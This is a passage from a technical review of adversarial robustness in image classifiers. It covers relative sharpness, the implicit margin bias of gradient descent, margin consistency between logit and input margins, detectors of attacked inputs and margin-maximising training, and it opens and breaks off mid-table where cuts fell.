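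‖w‖² · ‖φ‖² · Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ),

where w is the final layer's weight matrix, φ is the feature vector and pⱼ is the probability of class j. Larger weights and features increase relative sharpness, while confidence reduces it. With two classes, the sum is 0.5 for a tie and about 0.02 when the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01.

Multiplying all the logits by a constant changes both ‖w‖ and the confidence. The table shows the effect on the linear classifier at x = (2, 1), using the two-class form ‖w‖²‖x‖²p(1 − p).

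| w | Logit margin | Relative sharpness | Smallest flipping change to w, as a share of ‖w‖ | ℓ2 input margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.03, 0.04) | 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.894 | 2 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.894 | 2 |
| (3, 4) | 10 | 0.006 | 0.894 | 2 |
| (30, 40) | 100 | 5 × 10⁻⁴⁰ | 0.894 | 2 |

Relative sharpness varies greatly across the rows of the table, although the relative parameter margin and the input margin stay the same. It is low at both ends, where the classifier is very unsure or very sure. It therefore can't rank networks by robustness unless their logits have comparable scales.

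Walter and colleagues do prove a link between relative sharpness and local robustness. Suppose the inputs have length at most 1, the features have length at least r, and the earlier layers have Lipschitz constant L. The argument has three steps:

1. An input change of length δ changes the features by at most a share Lδ/r of their length.
2. The identity turns this into a change of the final layer's weights by the same share.
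3. A Taylor expansion of the loss around the current weights bounds the effect of that change.

With k classes, m features and relative sharpness κ, the loss at a minimum rises by at most

L²δ²κ/(2r²) + kmL⁶δ³/(24r³).

Lower relative sharpness shrinks the first term but not the second, so the guaranteed radius has a ceiling even when κ is zero. Suppose there are 10 classes and 512 features, r and L are both 1, and the loss starts near zero. The radius within which the bound guarantees a loss below log 2, and therefore a true-class probability above one half, is then at most 0.148. If L is 10, the ceiling falls to 0.0015. Walter and colleagues don't claim that the bound is tight in practice.

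The bound also omits the first-order term of the expansion, on the grounds that the gradient is zero at a minimum. For cross-entropy on a single input, the gradient can't be exactly zero with finite weights, because a larger logit margin always lowers the loss. With w = (3, 4) and x = (2, 1), a 10% change gives a first-order term of up to 5.1 × 10⁻⁵, nearly twice the second-order term of 2.8 × 10⁻⁵. The bound is therefore an approximation for trained classifiers.

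To test the theory, Walter and colleagues multiplied the final-layer weights of trained image networks by factors from 0.25 to 50. They measured the loss along the path of a weak attack limited to a total ℓ2 size of 0.025. Larger factors made the network flatter and greatly reduced the rise in loss. With a factor of 50, one example's loss stayed almost constant along the path and then rose sharply.

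We would expect this from rescaling alone. If an input change lowers a two-class score from 2 to 1, the loss rises from 0.13 to 0.31. If the score is multiplied by 10, the same input change lowers it from 20 to 10, and the loss rises by less than 0.0001. If a larger change lowers the original score to −1, the loss is 1.3 in the original network and 10 in the rescaled one. The loss of the flatter, rescaled network barely changes until the input is close to the boundary, but rescaling does not change the distance to the boundary.

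Within a single unscaled network, images with lower relative sharpness had wider regions of stable loss. This is better evidence for a link between stability to weight changes and stability to input changes, but low relative sharpness mostly reflects high confidence, so a confidence score might have shown the same pattern.

Walter and colleagues also tracked relative sharpness along the path of a stronger attack, with an ℓ∞ size of 8/255. It rose to a peak at the decision boundary, then fell almost to zero while the loss kept growing. The attack ended in a flat region where the network was confidently wrong, which the paper calls the "Uncanny Valley". This can happen because the closed form for relative sharpness doesn't depend on the true label. A two-class score of −10 has the same relative sharpness as a score of 10, so flatness at an input is no evidence that the prediction is correct.

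### Gradient descent favours a large normalised margin

Training may also favour a large normalised margin without anyone asking for it. The tendency of a training method to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well is its implicit bias. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, study the smallest normalised margin in the training set. Once the training loss is low enough, gradient descent increases a smoothed version of this margin. In the limit, the weights approach the direction of a solution to the first-order conditions of the following problem:

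minimise ‖θ‖² while giving every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

A KKT point of the margin-maximisation problem need not be its best solution. For a linear classifier without a constant term, this is the problem a support vector machine solves, so a larger normalised margin means a larger input margin. Lyu and Li therefore suggested that training for longer might make networks more robust.

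In one very small network, gradient descent does approach the best possible input margin, but extremely slowly. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* analyses a network with two ReLU units and two training points, at −1 and 1, so the best possible input margin is 1. After t steps, the margin falls short of this by an amount proportional to 1/ln(t). With zero initial biases, the boundary starts in the ideal place and training first pushes it away. In about 10% of the runs that fit the data, the two units' weights must differ by about 100 for the margin to be within 0.01 of the best. By the paper's update rules, this would take roughly 10⁴⁴ steps at the step size used in its experiments.

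### A large normalised margin with a small input margin

In higher dimensions, gradient descent can approach the wrong network altogether. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, prove this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer of any width, trained on two classes with an exponential or logistic loss. They analyse gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and assume that it fits all the training data. The main theorem also requires the following:

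- The training inputs have length √d in d dimensions.
- They are nearly orthogonal. If p is the largest absolute inner product between two of them, there are at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)) training inputs.
- Each class contains at least a fixed share of the examples.

Any two inputs are at most 2√d apart, so no network can have input margins much larger than √d on both classes. Vardi and colleagues begin by constructing a network with margins of this order. If no two inputs have an inner product above cd in absolute value, for some fixed c below 1, changing the network's prediction on any training example requires an ℓ2 change to the input larger than (1 − c)√d/4.

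They then prove that every KKT point of the norm-minimising problem is far less robust. With n training examples, a single perturbation of length order √(d/n) flips the predicted class of every one when it is subtracted from the examples in one class and added to those in the other. If n is proportional to d and the inner products stay bounded, this length doesn't grow with d. For inputs drawn at random from the sphere, the theorem holds for up to about √d/log d examples, and at that limit the perturbation is about d^(1/4) long, up to logarithmic factors. At d = 10,000, √d is 100 and d^(1/4) is 10.

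An example from the paper shows why the two margins conflict. The training set has d examples, half in class A and half in class B. Each example has one nonzero coordinate, equal to √d, in a position that no other example uses. Two networks each have one hidden unit per example, with incoming weights that point along that example. Each network's output layer adds the class A units and subtracts the class B units.

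In the robust network, each unit has a bias of −1 and incoming weights large enough for its own example to produce an output of 1. Every other example is √d/2 away from activating it. In the other network, the biases are zero and the incoming weights are half as large. Each example still gets a score of 1 on its correct side, but it lies exactly at the threshold for activating every other unit. A small perturbation can slightly activate all 5,000 units of the opposite class, and their combined effect outweighs that of the example's own unit.

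The table gives the results for d = 10,000. The weight sizes are measured after rescaling each unit's incoming and outgoing weights to equal length, which does not change any output.

| | Biases of −1 | No biases |
|---|---|---|
| Score of every training example on its correct side | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of squared weights | 20,004 | 200 |
| Normalised margin (score ÷ sum of squared weights) | 0.00005 | 0.005 |
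| ℓ2 input margin | at least 50 | at most 1.41 |

The network without biases has 100 times the normalised margin but less than a thirtieth of the input margin. Biases make each unit selective, which protects against input changes, but they also add to the size of the weights. Linear classifiers don't have this trade-off.

Vardi and colleagues' experiments suggest that the effect extends beyond the theorem's limit on the number of examples. They trained networks on random points from the sphere with random labels, in 100 to 1,000 dimensions, with between d^0.5 and d^1.5 examples. In every setting, a single perturbation much shorter than √d flipped the predictions for all the examples whose scores were within 10% of the smallest. These made up at least 92% of each training set. Increasing the width from 100 to 8,000 hidden units barely changed the perturbation's size. But random labels can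 only be memorised, so these experiments don't show what happens on new examples.

### How general the negative result is

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) extend the theorem to new examples and much larger training sets in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*. Their data come from k clusters with nearly orthogonal centres of length √d, and every example in a cluster has the same label. With high probability, gradient flow leads to a network that classifies new examples correctly, but a perturbation of length on the order of √(d/k) changes the predicted label for almost all of them. A robust network exists for which changing the label takes a perturbation longer than √d/8. The trained network is sensitive to changes in all k cluster directions at once, while the robust network is sensitive near each input only to the direction of that input's cluster.

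The result needs many clusters, because √(d/k) is much smaller than √d only when k is large. The paper's assumptions also require at least about 1.4 million dimensions when the noise around each centre has a standard deviation of 1 per coordinate, even for two clusters with orthogonal centres. Less noise lowers this minimum a great deal. Ordinary photographs are also far from orthogonal to one another, since their pixel values are never negative. The theorems prove that a large normalised margin doesn't guarantee a large input margin, but given these limits, they don't establish that this mechanism causes the adversarial examples of practical image classifiers.

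Changing the architecture can make the network robust on the same kind of data. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) shows that gradient flow finds a robust network when a polynomial ReLU replaces the ordinary one. *Feature Averaging* (2024) attributes the lack of robustness to hidden units that learn weighted averages of useful features instead of separating them. This is consistent with the sensitivity to all clusters at once.

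Smaller weights can make a network more robust. *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network* (2023) describes a result by Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi for data that lie in a low-dimensional subspace. Training produces networks that are not robust, but smaller initial weights or a penalty on weight size make them more robust to perturbations orthogonal to the subspace. Without a penalty, gradient descent never changes the first-layer weights in those directions, because no training input has a component there. Their random initial values in those directions therefore remain and affect the output when an attacker moves the input off the subspace.

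The margin that training favours also depends on the optimiser. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) extends the theory to steepest descent in norms other than ℓ2, so the normalised margin must use a different norm for the weights. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) reviews related results for other optimisers. A theorem about the ℓ2 normalised margin therefore doesn't necessarily apply to a network trained with another optimiser.

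### Matching neighbourhoods in the whole network

A more favourable theorem extends the link from one layer to all the weights. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, match every input change of length up to γ with a weight change that produces the same outputs. The weight change needs a length of at most

γ × (largest rate at which input changes move the outputs) ÷ (smallest rate at which weight changes move them),

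with the ratio taken at its largest over the dataset. The smallest rate here is for the output direction that responds least to the weights. If the loss stays low throughout this neighbourhood of the weights, it also stays low for all input changes up to γ.

In the linear example, the two rates are 5 and √5, so input changes of up to 2 correspond to weight changes of up to 4.47, which are exactly the two margins. The theorem concerns stability out to a stated distance, as a margin does, unlike a second derivative at one point. But if even one example has an output direction that hardly responds to the weights, the required neighbourhood becomes too large to be useful.

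The theorem can fail for larger changes because the rates describe only the network's slopes at the starting point. The network with the score 1 − 3·max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂), from the discussion of input margins, is a counterexample. At (−0.2, 0.2), its score responds to the input at a rate of 1. If the constant 1 is the only weight that can change, the weight rate is also 1. If the theorem held for larger changes, a weight change of at most 0.45 could therefore match the effect of any input change of up to 0.45. But an input change of length 0.45 can switch on the first unit and lower the score by more than 0.8, which takes a weight change of more than 0.8 to match.

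### Training networks to tolerate weight changes

Some methods train for stability to weight changes directly, and several studies report better robustness as a result. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) adds weight changes to adversarial training. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Perturb the training inputs to increase the loss.
2. Perturb the weights, within a fixed limit, to increase the loss on those inputs further.
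3. Update the original weights to reduce the loss under both perturbations.

*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) supports the reasoning behind this method. Among the models it tested, those whose loss on adversarial inputs was flatter with respect to the weights also had lower loss on adversarial versions of test images. Adversarial weight perturbation reduced but didn't eliminate robust overfitting, in which robustness on test images deteriorates as training continues.

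The loss here already includes an attack on the input, so its flatness differs from the kind Walter and colleagues study. This flatness may help robustness carry over from training images to test images, but the network is robust because it trains on adversarial inputs. The evidence therefore doesn't show that flatness makes a network robust when it is trained only on clean images.

*Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) also reports a flatter loss surface alongside higher robust accuracy, but its evidence is weaker. It plots the loss along two random directions of fixed length in weight space. A network with larger weights can look flatter in such a plot because the same change is smaller relative to its weights.

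Sharpness-aware minimisation is a cleaner test because it perturbs only the weights. At each step, it looks for a small weight change that increases the loss on clean training images, then updates the weights to reduce the loss under that change. Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, found that the method made networks more robust to adversarial inputs than standard training did, without reducing clean accuracy. They suggest it can replace adversarial training under certain requirements, since adversarial training takes more computation and lowers clean accuracy.

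*On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) reports the same kind of improvement and attributes it to the network implicitly learning robust features. It tests ℓ2 perturbations of size 32/255 (about 0.125), a quarter of the usual 0.5. An improvement at this size is consistent with a link between weight stability and robustness close to each input, but it doesn't establish robustness at the usual size. Nor does it show that flatness caused the improvement, because sharpness-aware minimization also changes which features the network learns.

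*Interpreting Adversarial Robustness* (2018) compared visualisations of networks in weight space and input space. It found no obvious relationship between the loss surface in weight space and performance under attack, but the shape of the decision surface in input space correlated well with robustness.

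## When the logit margin ranks inputs by their input margin

Computing an image's logit margin takes one forward pass, whereas estimating its input margin takes an attack that may need thousands. If the two margins rank images in the same order, an operator could use logit margins to find a classifier's easily attacked inputs without running attacks. The two rankings are identical for a linear classifier. For most adversarially trained image networks, they are close enough to be useful, but there are exceptions that nobody has fully explained.

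### Margin consistency and thresholds

Ngnawé and colleagues call a model margin-consistent if its logit margins and input margins put inputs in the same order, ties included. They call an input non-robust at perturbation size ε if its input margin is at most ε. They prove that a model is margin-consistent if and only if, for every ε, some logit-margin threshold separates the non-robust inputs from the robust ones.

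To see that it is sufficient, take any finite set of inputs and any ε.

1. Among the non-robust inputs, pick the one with the largest input margin, and let λ be its logit margin.
2. Every other non-robust input has an input margin no larger than this one's, so by consistency its logit margin is at most λ.
3. Every robust input has a larger input margin, so its logit margin is above λ.

(If no input is non-robust, any threshold below all the logit margins will do.)

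To see that the condition is necessary, suppose input a is nearer the boundary than input b but has at least as large a logit margin. If ε equals a's input margin, then a is non-robust and b is robust, but any threshold high enough to flag a also flags b. The one-hidden-unit network from the linear section has such a pair: one input at distance 2 from the boundary with a logit margin of 6, and another at distance 4 with a logit margin of 4. At ε = 3, a threshold must be at least 6 to flag the first input, so it also flags the second.

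The published proof skips the case of two inputs with equal input margins and different logit margins. Such a pair violates the definition, but a threshold can still treat both inputs correctly, since at any ε both are robust or both are non-robust. The theorem still holds if it covers the whole input space, because moving the input with the larger logit margin slightly towards its nearest boundary point makes its input margin the smaller of the two while its logit margin remains the larger, which gives a reversed pair. On a finite test set, one can ignore such ties.

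A reversed pair matters only when ε falls between the two input margins. In the example, a threshold works at ε = 1, where both inputs are robust, and at ε = 5, where neither is. Kendall's correlation, by contrast, counts every pair. Without ties, it is the share of pairs that the two margins put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 0.75 means that 87.5% of pairs agree. The AUROC at a given ε counts only pairs with one robust and one non-robust input. The input margins in these pairs tend to be further apart, which makes the pairs easier to order, so the AUROC is usually higher than the share of all pairs that agree.

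### Results on adversarially trained networks

Ngnawé and colleagues tested 19 CIFAR-10 and 13 CIFAR-100 networks, all adversarially trained. Most came from RobustBench, a public collection of defended models, and they included convolutional networks and transformers. The researchers ran FAB on all 10,000 test images without limiting the perturbation size and compared the ℓ∞ distances it found with the logit margins.

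The Kendall correlation was between 0.68 and 0.82 for 17 of the 19 CIFAR-10 networks, and 0.28 and 0.43 for the other two. It was between 0.74 and 0.85 for all 13 CIFAR-100 networks. At ε = 8/255, the AUROC for detecting non-robust images was between 0.930 and 0.980 for the 30 networks with high correlations. The table shows a selection of the networks, with the two that had low correlations at the bottom. The last column is the share of robust images wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to detect 95% of the non-robust ones.

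| Network | Robust accuracy | Kendall correlation | AUROC | Robust images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, highest AUROC | 28.9% | 0.85 | 0.980 | 12.4% |
| CIFAR-100, lowest robust accuracy | 19.0% | 0.83 | 0.966 | 18.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training | 36.9% | 0.75 | 0.954 | 23.2% |
| CIFAR-10, larger of two transformers | 57.3% | 0.71 | 0.943 | 32.8% |
| CIFAR-10, XU80 | 63.9% | 0.43 | 0.833 | 83.4% |
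| CIFAR-10, DI0 | 41.4% | 0.28 | 0.675 | 82.6% |

Suppose the network with ordinary adversarial training is given 1,000 images, half of them non-robust. The threshold flags 475 of the 500 non-robust images, missing 25, and also flags about 116 robust ones, so about 80% of the flagged images are non-robust. This is good enough for choosing which images to attack or verify more thoroughly, the use that Ngnawé and colleagues suggest, but it doesn't guarantee that any single image is labeled correctly as robust or non-robust.

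More robust networks were not more consistent. XU80 had a high robust accuracy and a low correlation, while the CIFAR-100 network with the lowest robust accuracy had one of the higher correlations. A higher Kendall correlation also did not always mean better detection at 8/255. One CIFAR-10 network with a correlation of 0.73 had an AUROC of 0.969, better than the 0.954 of the network with ordinary adversarial training. The theorem covers only perfect consistency, so how well a partly consistent network detects vulnerable images at a particular ε has to be measured.

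The result also holds for other norms and larger images. Correlations were between 0.66 and 0.80 for ten CIFAR-10 networks trained for ℓ2 robustness, and between 0.63 and 0.78 for five ImageNet networks tested on 1,000 images. In one strongly consistent network, the correlation was high within every class, and classes with smaller input margins also had smaller logit margins. In a weakly consistent network, the correlation varied widely between classes, so a single threshold would work much better for some kinds of image than for others.

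Ngnawé and colleagues also use logit margins to estimate robust accuracy without attacking the whole test set. They attack a small random sample, choose the logit-margin threshold that best reproduces the sample's robust accuracy, and then count the correctly classified test images above it. With 300 attacked images, the average error was below 2 percentage points for most networks. The reduction in computation may be modest, though. If the true robust accuracy is 50%, attacking 300 random images and reporting the share that survive already gives an average error of about 2.3 points.

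### The two exceptions

The training methods behind the two exceptional networks suggest an explanation. XU80 comes from a method by Xu and colleagues (2023) that aims to enlarge input margins by controlling how the decision boundary moves during training. Ngnawé and colleagues give two different sources for DI0. In their main results table they credit Wu and colleagues, who introduced adversarial weight perturbation, but in their text and their table of pseudo-margin results they credit Ding and colleagues (2020), whose method maximises input margins directly. The label DI0 also points to Ding, so the main table is probably wrong.

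If so, both exceptions come from methods that enlarge input margins directly. Such training might move the boundary away from some images without increasing their logit margins to match, so that the two margins rank the images differently. This hypothesis is reasonable, but two networks aren't enough to establish it. The methods might instead make the input margins so similar that small errors in FAB's estimates change the ranking, or FAB might be less accurate on these two networks. The ℓ2 network with the matching label, DI02, also provides some evidence against a simple causal explanation. It has the same architecture as DI0, yet its correlation is 0.66, which is the lowest of the ten ℓ2 networks but far above 0.28. A proper test would be to train one architecture with and without the margin-enlarging step and measure the distances with several attacks.

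For both exceptions, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small second network to predict the input margin from the features that enter the classifier's final layer. It has five layers of 512 units and outputs one number, the pseudo-margin. They used FAB to estimate the input margins of 5,000 training images, trained the second network to match the estimates on 4,000 of them, and kept 1,000 for validation.

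| | DI0, logit margin | DI0, pseudo-margin | XU80, logit margin | XU80, pseudo-margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall correlation | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| AUROC at 8/255 | 0.675 | 0.885 | 0.833 | 0.937 |
| Robust images flagged when 95% of non-robust ones are caught | 82.6% | 51.1% | 83.4% | 33.0% |

The features of both networks therefore contain information about distance that is missing from the gap between the top two logits. The pseudo-margin is only a partial fix, since both correlations remain below 0.68, the lowest correlation among the other 30 networks. It also requires a new set of attacks for each classifier, and it will reproduce any systematic error in the distances used to train it.

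### What could make the rankings agree

Adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to their inputs, but a small Lipschitz constant alone can't explain the agreement between their logit margins and input margins. It only limits how large the logit margin can be at a given distance from the boundary. Suppose the gap between the top two logits changes by at most 5 per unit of input change. An input at distance 1 from the boundary then has a logit margin of at most 5, and an input at distance 2 has one of at most 10. The first input could have a logit margin of 4 and the second a logit margin of 1, which would reverse the order.

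The Lipschitz constant limits how quickly the gap between logits can close as the input moves, but not how slowly. The Lipschitz guarantee, which *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) also sets out, therefore gives a lower bound on the input margin but no upper bound, so a small logit margin doesn't imply a small input margin. A matching lower limit on how quickly the gap closes would be enough to order most pairs of inputs. For example, if every logit margin were between 4 and 5 times the input margin, an input more than 1.25 times as far from the boundary as another would always have the larger logit margin.

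One way to deal with varying sensitivity is to measure it for each input. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) proves that the guaranteed radius around an input depends on the ratio of its logit margin to a local Lipschitz constant, which limits the network's sensitivity near that input. The paper's training method controls the average change in the class probabilities under random perturbations, which is a weaker constraint. This average can be low for a confident network even if its logits fall quickly in the direction an attacker would choose.

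*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) similarly adjusts the margin for a linear readout, a score computed as a linear function of a model's representation. Its adjusted margin is the smallest attack budget that flips a linear approximation of the prediction. The paper then uses the distributions of the margins and the sensitivities to bound the share of inputs that an attacker can flip at a given budget. For example, if 95% of inputs have a sensitivity of at most 3, a budget of 0.1 can lower their scores by at most 0.3, so the flippable share is at most 5% plus the share of inputs with margins below 0.3. The calculation is still first-order, so an input where the sensitivity is zero can still be close to a boundary, as in the two-unit network. It also needs more than a forward pass, which makes it slower to compute than the logit margin.

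Ngnawé and colleagues hypothesize that the plain logit margin is enough to rank inputs by their input margin when the layers before the last one preserve distances up to a constant factor, at least in directions perpendicular to the decision boundary.

1. An input's distance to the boundary is then a fixed multiple of its features' distance to the boundary in feature space.
2. If the weight vectors of all pairs of classes are equally far apart, the distance in feature space is a fixed multiple of the logit margin.
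3. The input margin is therefore a fixed multiple of the logit margin, and the two rank inputs identically.

The factor in the first step has to be the same for all inputs. If the layers scale distances by a different factor around each input, the order can be wrong. The condition is also stronger than necessary, because a network whose logit margin always equalled the square of the distance to the boundary would rank inputs correctly without preserving distances.

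As evidence, the researchers measured the distance in feature space between each image and the adversarial example that FAB found for it. This distance correlated with both the input margin and the logit margin. These correlations fit the hypothesis, but they don't show that the factor is constant, and networks with other geometries could produce them too. The hypothesis also hasn't been tested as a prediction, for example by checking whether networks that preserve distances better are more consistent.

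Long training might destroy the agreement through neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. When training continues well past zero training error, the features of each class shrink towards a single point, the class mean. The class means line up with the final layer's weight vectors in a symmetric arrangement, with every pair of classes equally far apart. This satisfies the second step above but breaks the first. If every picture of a cat had the same features, all those pictures would have the same logit margin, even if some were ten times as far from the boundary as others.

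Real networks don't collapse completely, and Ngnawé and colleagues argue that the remaining differences within a class carry the information about distance. They did not measure how the correlation changes as a network approaches collapse, so it is plausible but unconfirmed that collapse weakens it. Collapse may also be less complete on test images, which matter for detection, than on training images.

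### Conditions the tests leave out

Every network in the study was adversarially trained. On a standard network, attacks at the usual perturbation sizes succeed on practically every image, so there are almost no robust images to separate from the non-robust ones. The results don't show whether the logit margin ranks the very small input margins of a standard network. The researchers also tested only images from the training distribution and left other distributions to future work.

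The distances come from an attack and are therefore upper bounds, as Scionis and colleagues note for minimum-norm attacks in general. Random errors in the distances would usually lower the measured correlation below its true value, but systematic errors could raise it. An attack that follows the logits may be less likely to reach the nearest boundary point when the logit margin is large. It would then overestimate the distance for those images, and the high correlations would be partly due to these errors. Repeating the measurement with a stronger combination of attacks, or with exact solvers on small networks, would show how large this effect is.

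Detecting vulnerable images is also different from detecting mistakes, because a prediction for an image near the boundary can be right or wrong. The two are related, however, and *RAT* (2025) uses the ℓ∞ input margin as a confidence score for catching misclassified images. It introduces two faster ways to estimate the margin and reports that the score beats other common confidence measures on many benchmarks. This result is evidence that images near the boundary are more often misclassified, but it doesn't show whether the logit margin would rank them in the same order.

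Later work has used margin consistency without always testing it. In *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026) classify slides of lung tissue into five cancer subtypes, using 203,226 image patches from 143 slides. Their network takes a weighted average of the features of a slide's patches and computes one logit margin for the slide. They treat slides with small logit margins as brittle and give them more weight in training. With margins scaled from 0 to 1 and typical settings, a slide with a margin of 0.2 might have a weight of 1.95 in the loss, and one with a margin of 0.8 a weight of only 1.05.

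They report Kendall correlations of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation, which they describe as alignment between the feature space and the logits. If the final layer is linear, much of that alignment follows from algebra. Correlating features with logits doesn't test the step from the input to the features, which is the uncertain one. These figures therefore can't be compared with those of Ngnawé and colleagues, who compared logit margins with distances in input space.

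Sabouri Rad and colleagues also try to prevent neural collapse by adding a contrastive loss, which pulls the features of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. This is an odd remedy, because pulling a class together is part of collapse. They find that this loss clusters the features too tightly, so they add another term to preserve finer differences between tissue patterns.

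### Inputs that have already been attacked

Finding clean inputs that an attacker could flip is a different task from detecting inputs that have already been altered. The logit margin alone can't separate altered inputs from clean ones, because a clean image near the decision boundary and an image that an attacker has just pushed across it both have small logit margins. A system that refuses every input with a small logit margin would refuse both.

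Ngnawé and colleagues checked the logit margins of the adversarial examples that FAB produced. In each network for which they report this, which doesn't include the two exceptions, at least 99% of the examples had logit margins below the threshold for flagging non-robust images. The highest threshold was 11.04, and in that network 99% of the examples had logit margins of at most 0.06. But FAB looks for the nearest boundary point and stops there. An attacker who keeps going past the boundary can produce an image that the network misclassifies with a large logit margin.

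A Lipschitz constant L limits that margin. Knowing the clean input's logit margin, q, tightens the limit of √2Lε given earlier for an ℓ2 attack of size ε. Zhang and colleagues prove that the attacked input's margin is then at most √2Lε − q, because the attacker has to remove the clean margin before creating one for the wrong class. With L = 5 and ε = 0.5, for example, √2Lε is 3.54, so an image with a clean margin of 3 can have a wrong-class margin of at most 0.54 after the attack. But the defender doesn't see the clean image, so the safe rule is still to refuse every input with a margin below 3.54.

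The researchers applied this rule to SortNet, a network built to have a known Lipschitz constant, and tested an approximate detector that estimates a local constant for each input. The table gives the share of clean CIFAR-10 images that each method refused. The certified rule caught all the attacks, and the approximate detector caught between 94.9% and 100% of them.

| ℓ2 size | Certified rule, SortNet | Approximate detector, SortNet | Approximate detector, standard network | Approximate detector, adversarially trained network |
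|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 9.3% | 29.5% | 7.0% |
| 0.3 | 31.5% | 21.3% | 74.8% | 18.0% |
| 0.5 | 58.5% | 35.3% | 92.7% | 29.8% |

In their discussion, Zhang and colleagues give 35–41% for the certified rule at 0.5, but those are the rates of the approximate detectors. They also report that a rule based on SortNet's own certified radius rejects 59.0% of clean images at 0.3, compared with 31.5% for their rule. The two rules are algebraically the same, since a margin below √2Lε means a certified radius below ε. With the same network and L, they would reject the same images, so the improvement must come from some other difference in the calculation.

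The approximate detector turns out to be simpler than its derivation suggests. It works as follows:

1. Attack the incoming input for up to ten steps, staying within an ℓ2 distance of ε.
2. Let m be the margin of the originally predicted class before this trial attack, and m′ its margin afterwards. If the class has flipped, m′ is zero or negative.
3. Use m − m′ as the estimate of √2Lε.
4. Refuse the input if m + m′ is at most m − m′.

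The last condition holds exactly when m′ ≤ 0, so the detector rejects an input if the defender's own attack can change its class within ε. This makes it a test for non-robust inputs. It detects attacked images because the clean original is within ε and has a different class. It also rejects clean images whose class can be changed within ε. Even a perfect search would reject them, which is why the detector is nearly useless on the standard network at 0.5 and works much better after adversarial training.

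The formal guarantee for the approximate detector holds only if the local estimate of L is large enough, and how large it has to be depends on the clean original. An operator who receives a suspicious image therefore can't check whether the guarantee applies, although researchers can in an experiment.

Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the detector and tries to make the wrong-class margin as large as possible. On CIFAR-10, the approximate detector still caught every attack, although the share with a formal guarantee fell from 76.4% to 9.0% at ε = 0.1. Using several trial perturbations instead of one raised that share to 98.0%. On ImageNet, at most 2.8% of the attempts both changed the prediction and escaped detection. A harder test would target the defender's search by looking for misclassified images from which ten gradient steps don't lead back across the boundary.

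The method is much weaker in ℓ∞, the norm Ngnawé and colleagues used for most of their tests. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, with a perturbation size of 2/255, a quarter of the usual size, a second version of the approximate detector caught every attack but rejected 90.5% of clean images.

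## Margins and the adversarial robustness of whole models

A model's robust accuracy at perturbation size ε is the share of inputs that it classifies correctly with an input margin above ε. Exact input margins on a test set therefore determine the robust accuracy on that set. Errors arise only from using estimates of the margins, a summary such as their average, or margins measured on other images, such as the training set.

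### What averages and minimums leave out

Suppose models A and B classify every test image correctly. A has an input margin of 1 on half the images and 9 on the other half, while B has a margin of 5 on all of them. Both averages are 5. At an attack size of ε = 4, A's robust accuracy is 50% and B's is 100%. At ε = 8, A's is still 50% and B's is 0%. The average margin is therefore not enough to determine which model is more robust at a given attack size.

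If misclassified images count as having a margin of zero, the average margin equals the area under the curve of robust accuracy against ε, because each of the n images contributes 1/n to robust accuracy until ε reaches its margin. A's curve stays at 100% up to ε = 1 and at 50% from there to ε = 9, so its area is 1 + 4 = 5. The average therefore gives equal weight to all perturbation sizes, including ones so large that they change what the picture shows.

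The minimum margin is the perturbation size at which the robust accuracy curve first drops below 100%. If one of 1,000 images had a margin of 0.01 instead of 5 under model B, the minimum would fall by a factor of 500, but robust accuracy at ε = 4 would fall only to 99.9%. A single misclassified image makes the minimum zero.

Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, argue that ordinary training increases a deep network's minimum margin but decreases its average margin, which helps accuracy and harms robustness. They report better robustness after adding a loss term that rewards a larger average margin. But a higher average doesn't always improve robustness. For example, moving the safer half of A's images from a margin of 9 to 19 would double A's average margin but leave its robust accuracy at 4 and 8 unchanged.

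### Training for larger margins

The large-margin loss that Elsayed and colleagues proposed in 2018 penalises an image when the first-order estimate of its distance to a rival class is below a chosen target. That estimate can be far too large, so a network can satisfy the loss even when the decision boundary is close to the image. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) argue in *MMA Training* that methods based on first-order estimates had not achieved strong robustness because they relied on local information.

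Their own method, max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, searches for the boundary with an attack. Its objective for a correctly classified image with input margin d is to minimise

max(0, d_max − d),

where d_max is a chosen cap. Misclassified images get an ordinary classification loss instead. Because of the cap, training gains nothing by moving an image that is already safe even further away. In terms of the curve, the objective maximises the area under robust accuracy between 0 and d_max. With a cap of 4, model A has an area of 2.5 and model B has 4, so B is better. With a cap of 9 or more, they tie.

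The nearest boundary point moves when the weights change, so it isn't obvious how to adjust the weights to increase the distance d. Ding and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a small step that lowers the loss at the current nearest boundary point increases d. A linear classifier with w = (3, 4) shows why it matters where the loss is lowered. For the input x = (2, 1), the nearest boundary point is (0.8, −0.6) and the ℓ2 margin is 2. The table compares two changes to w, both of length 0.5.

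| Change to w | New w | Logit margin | ℓ2 input margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | 10 | 2 |
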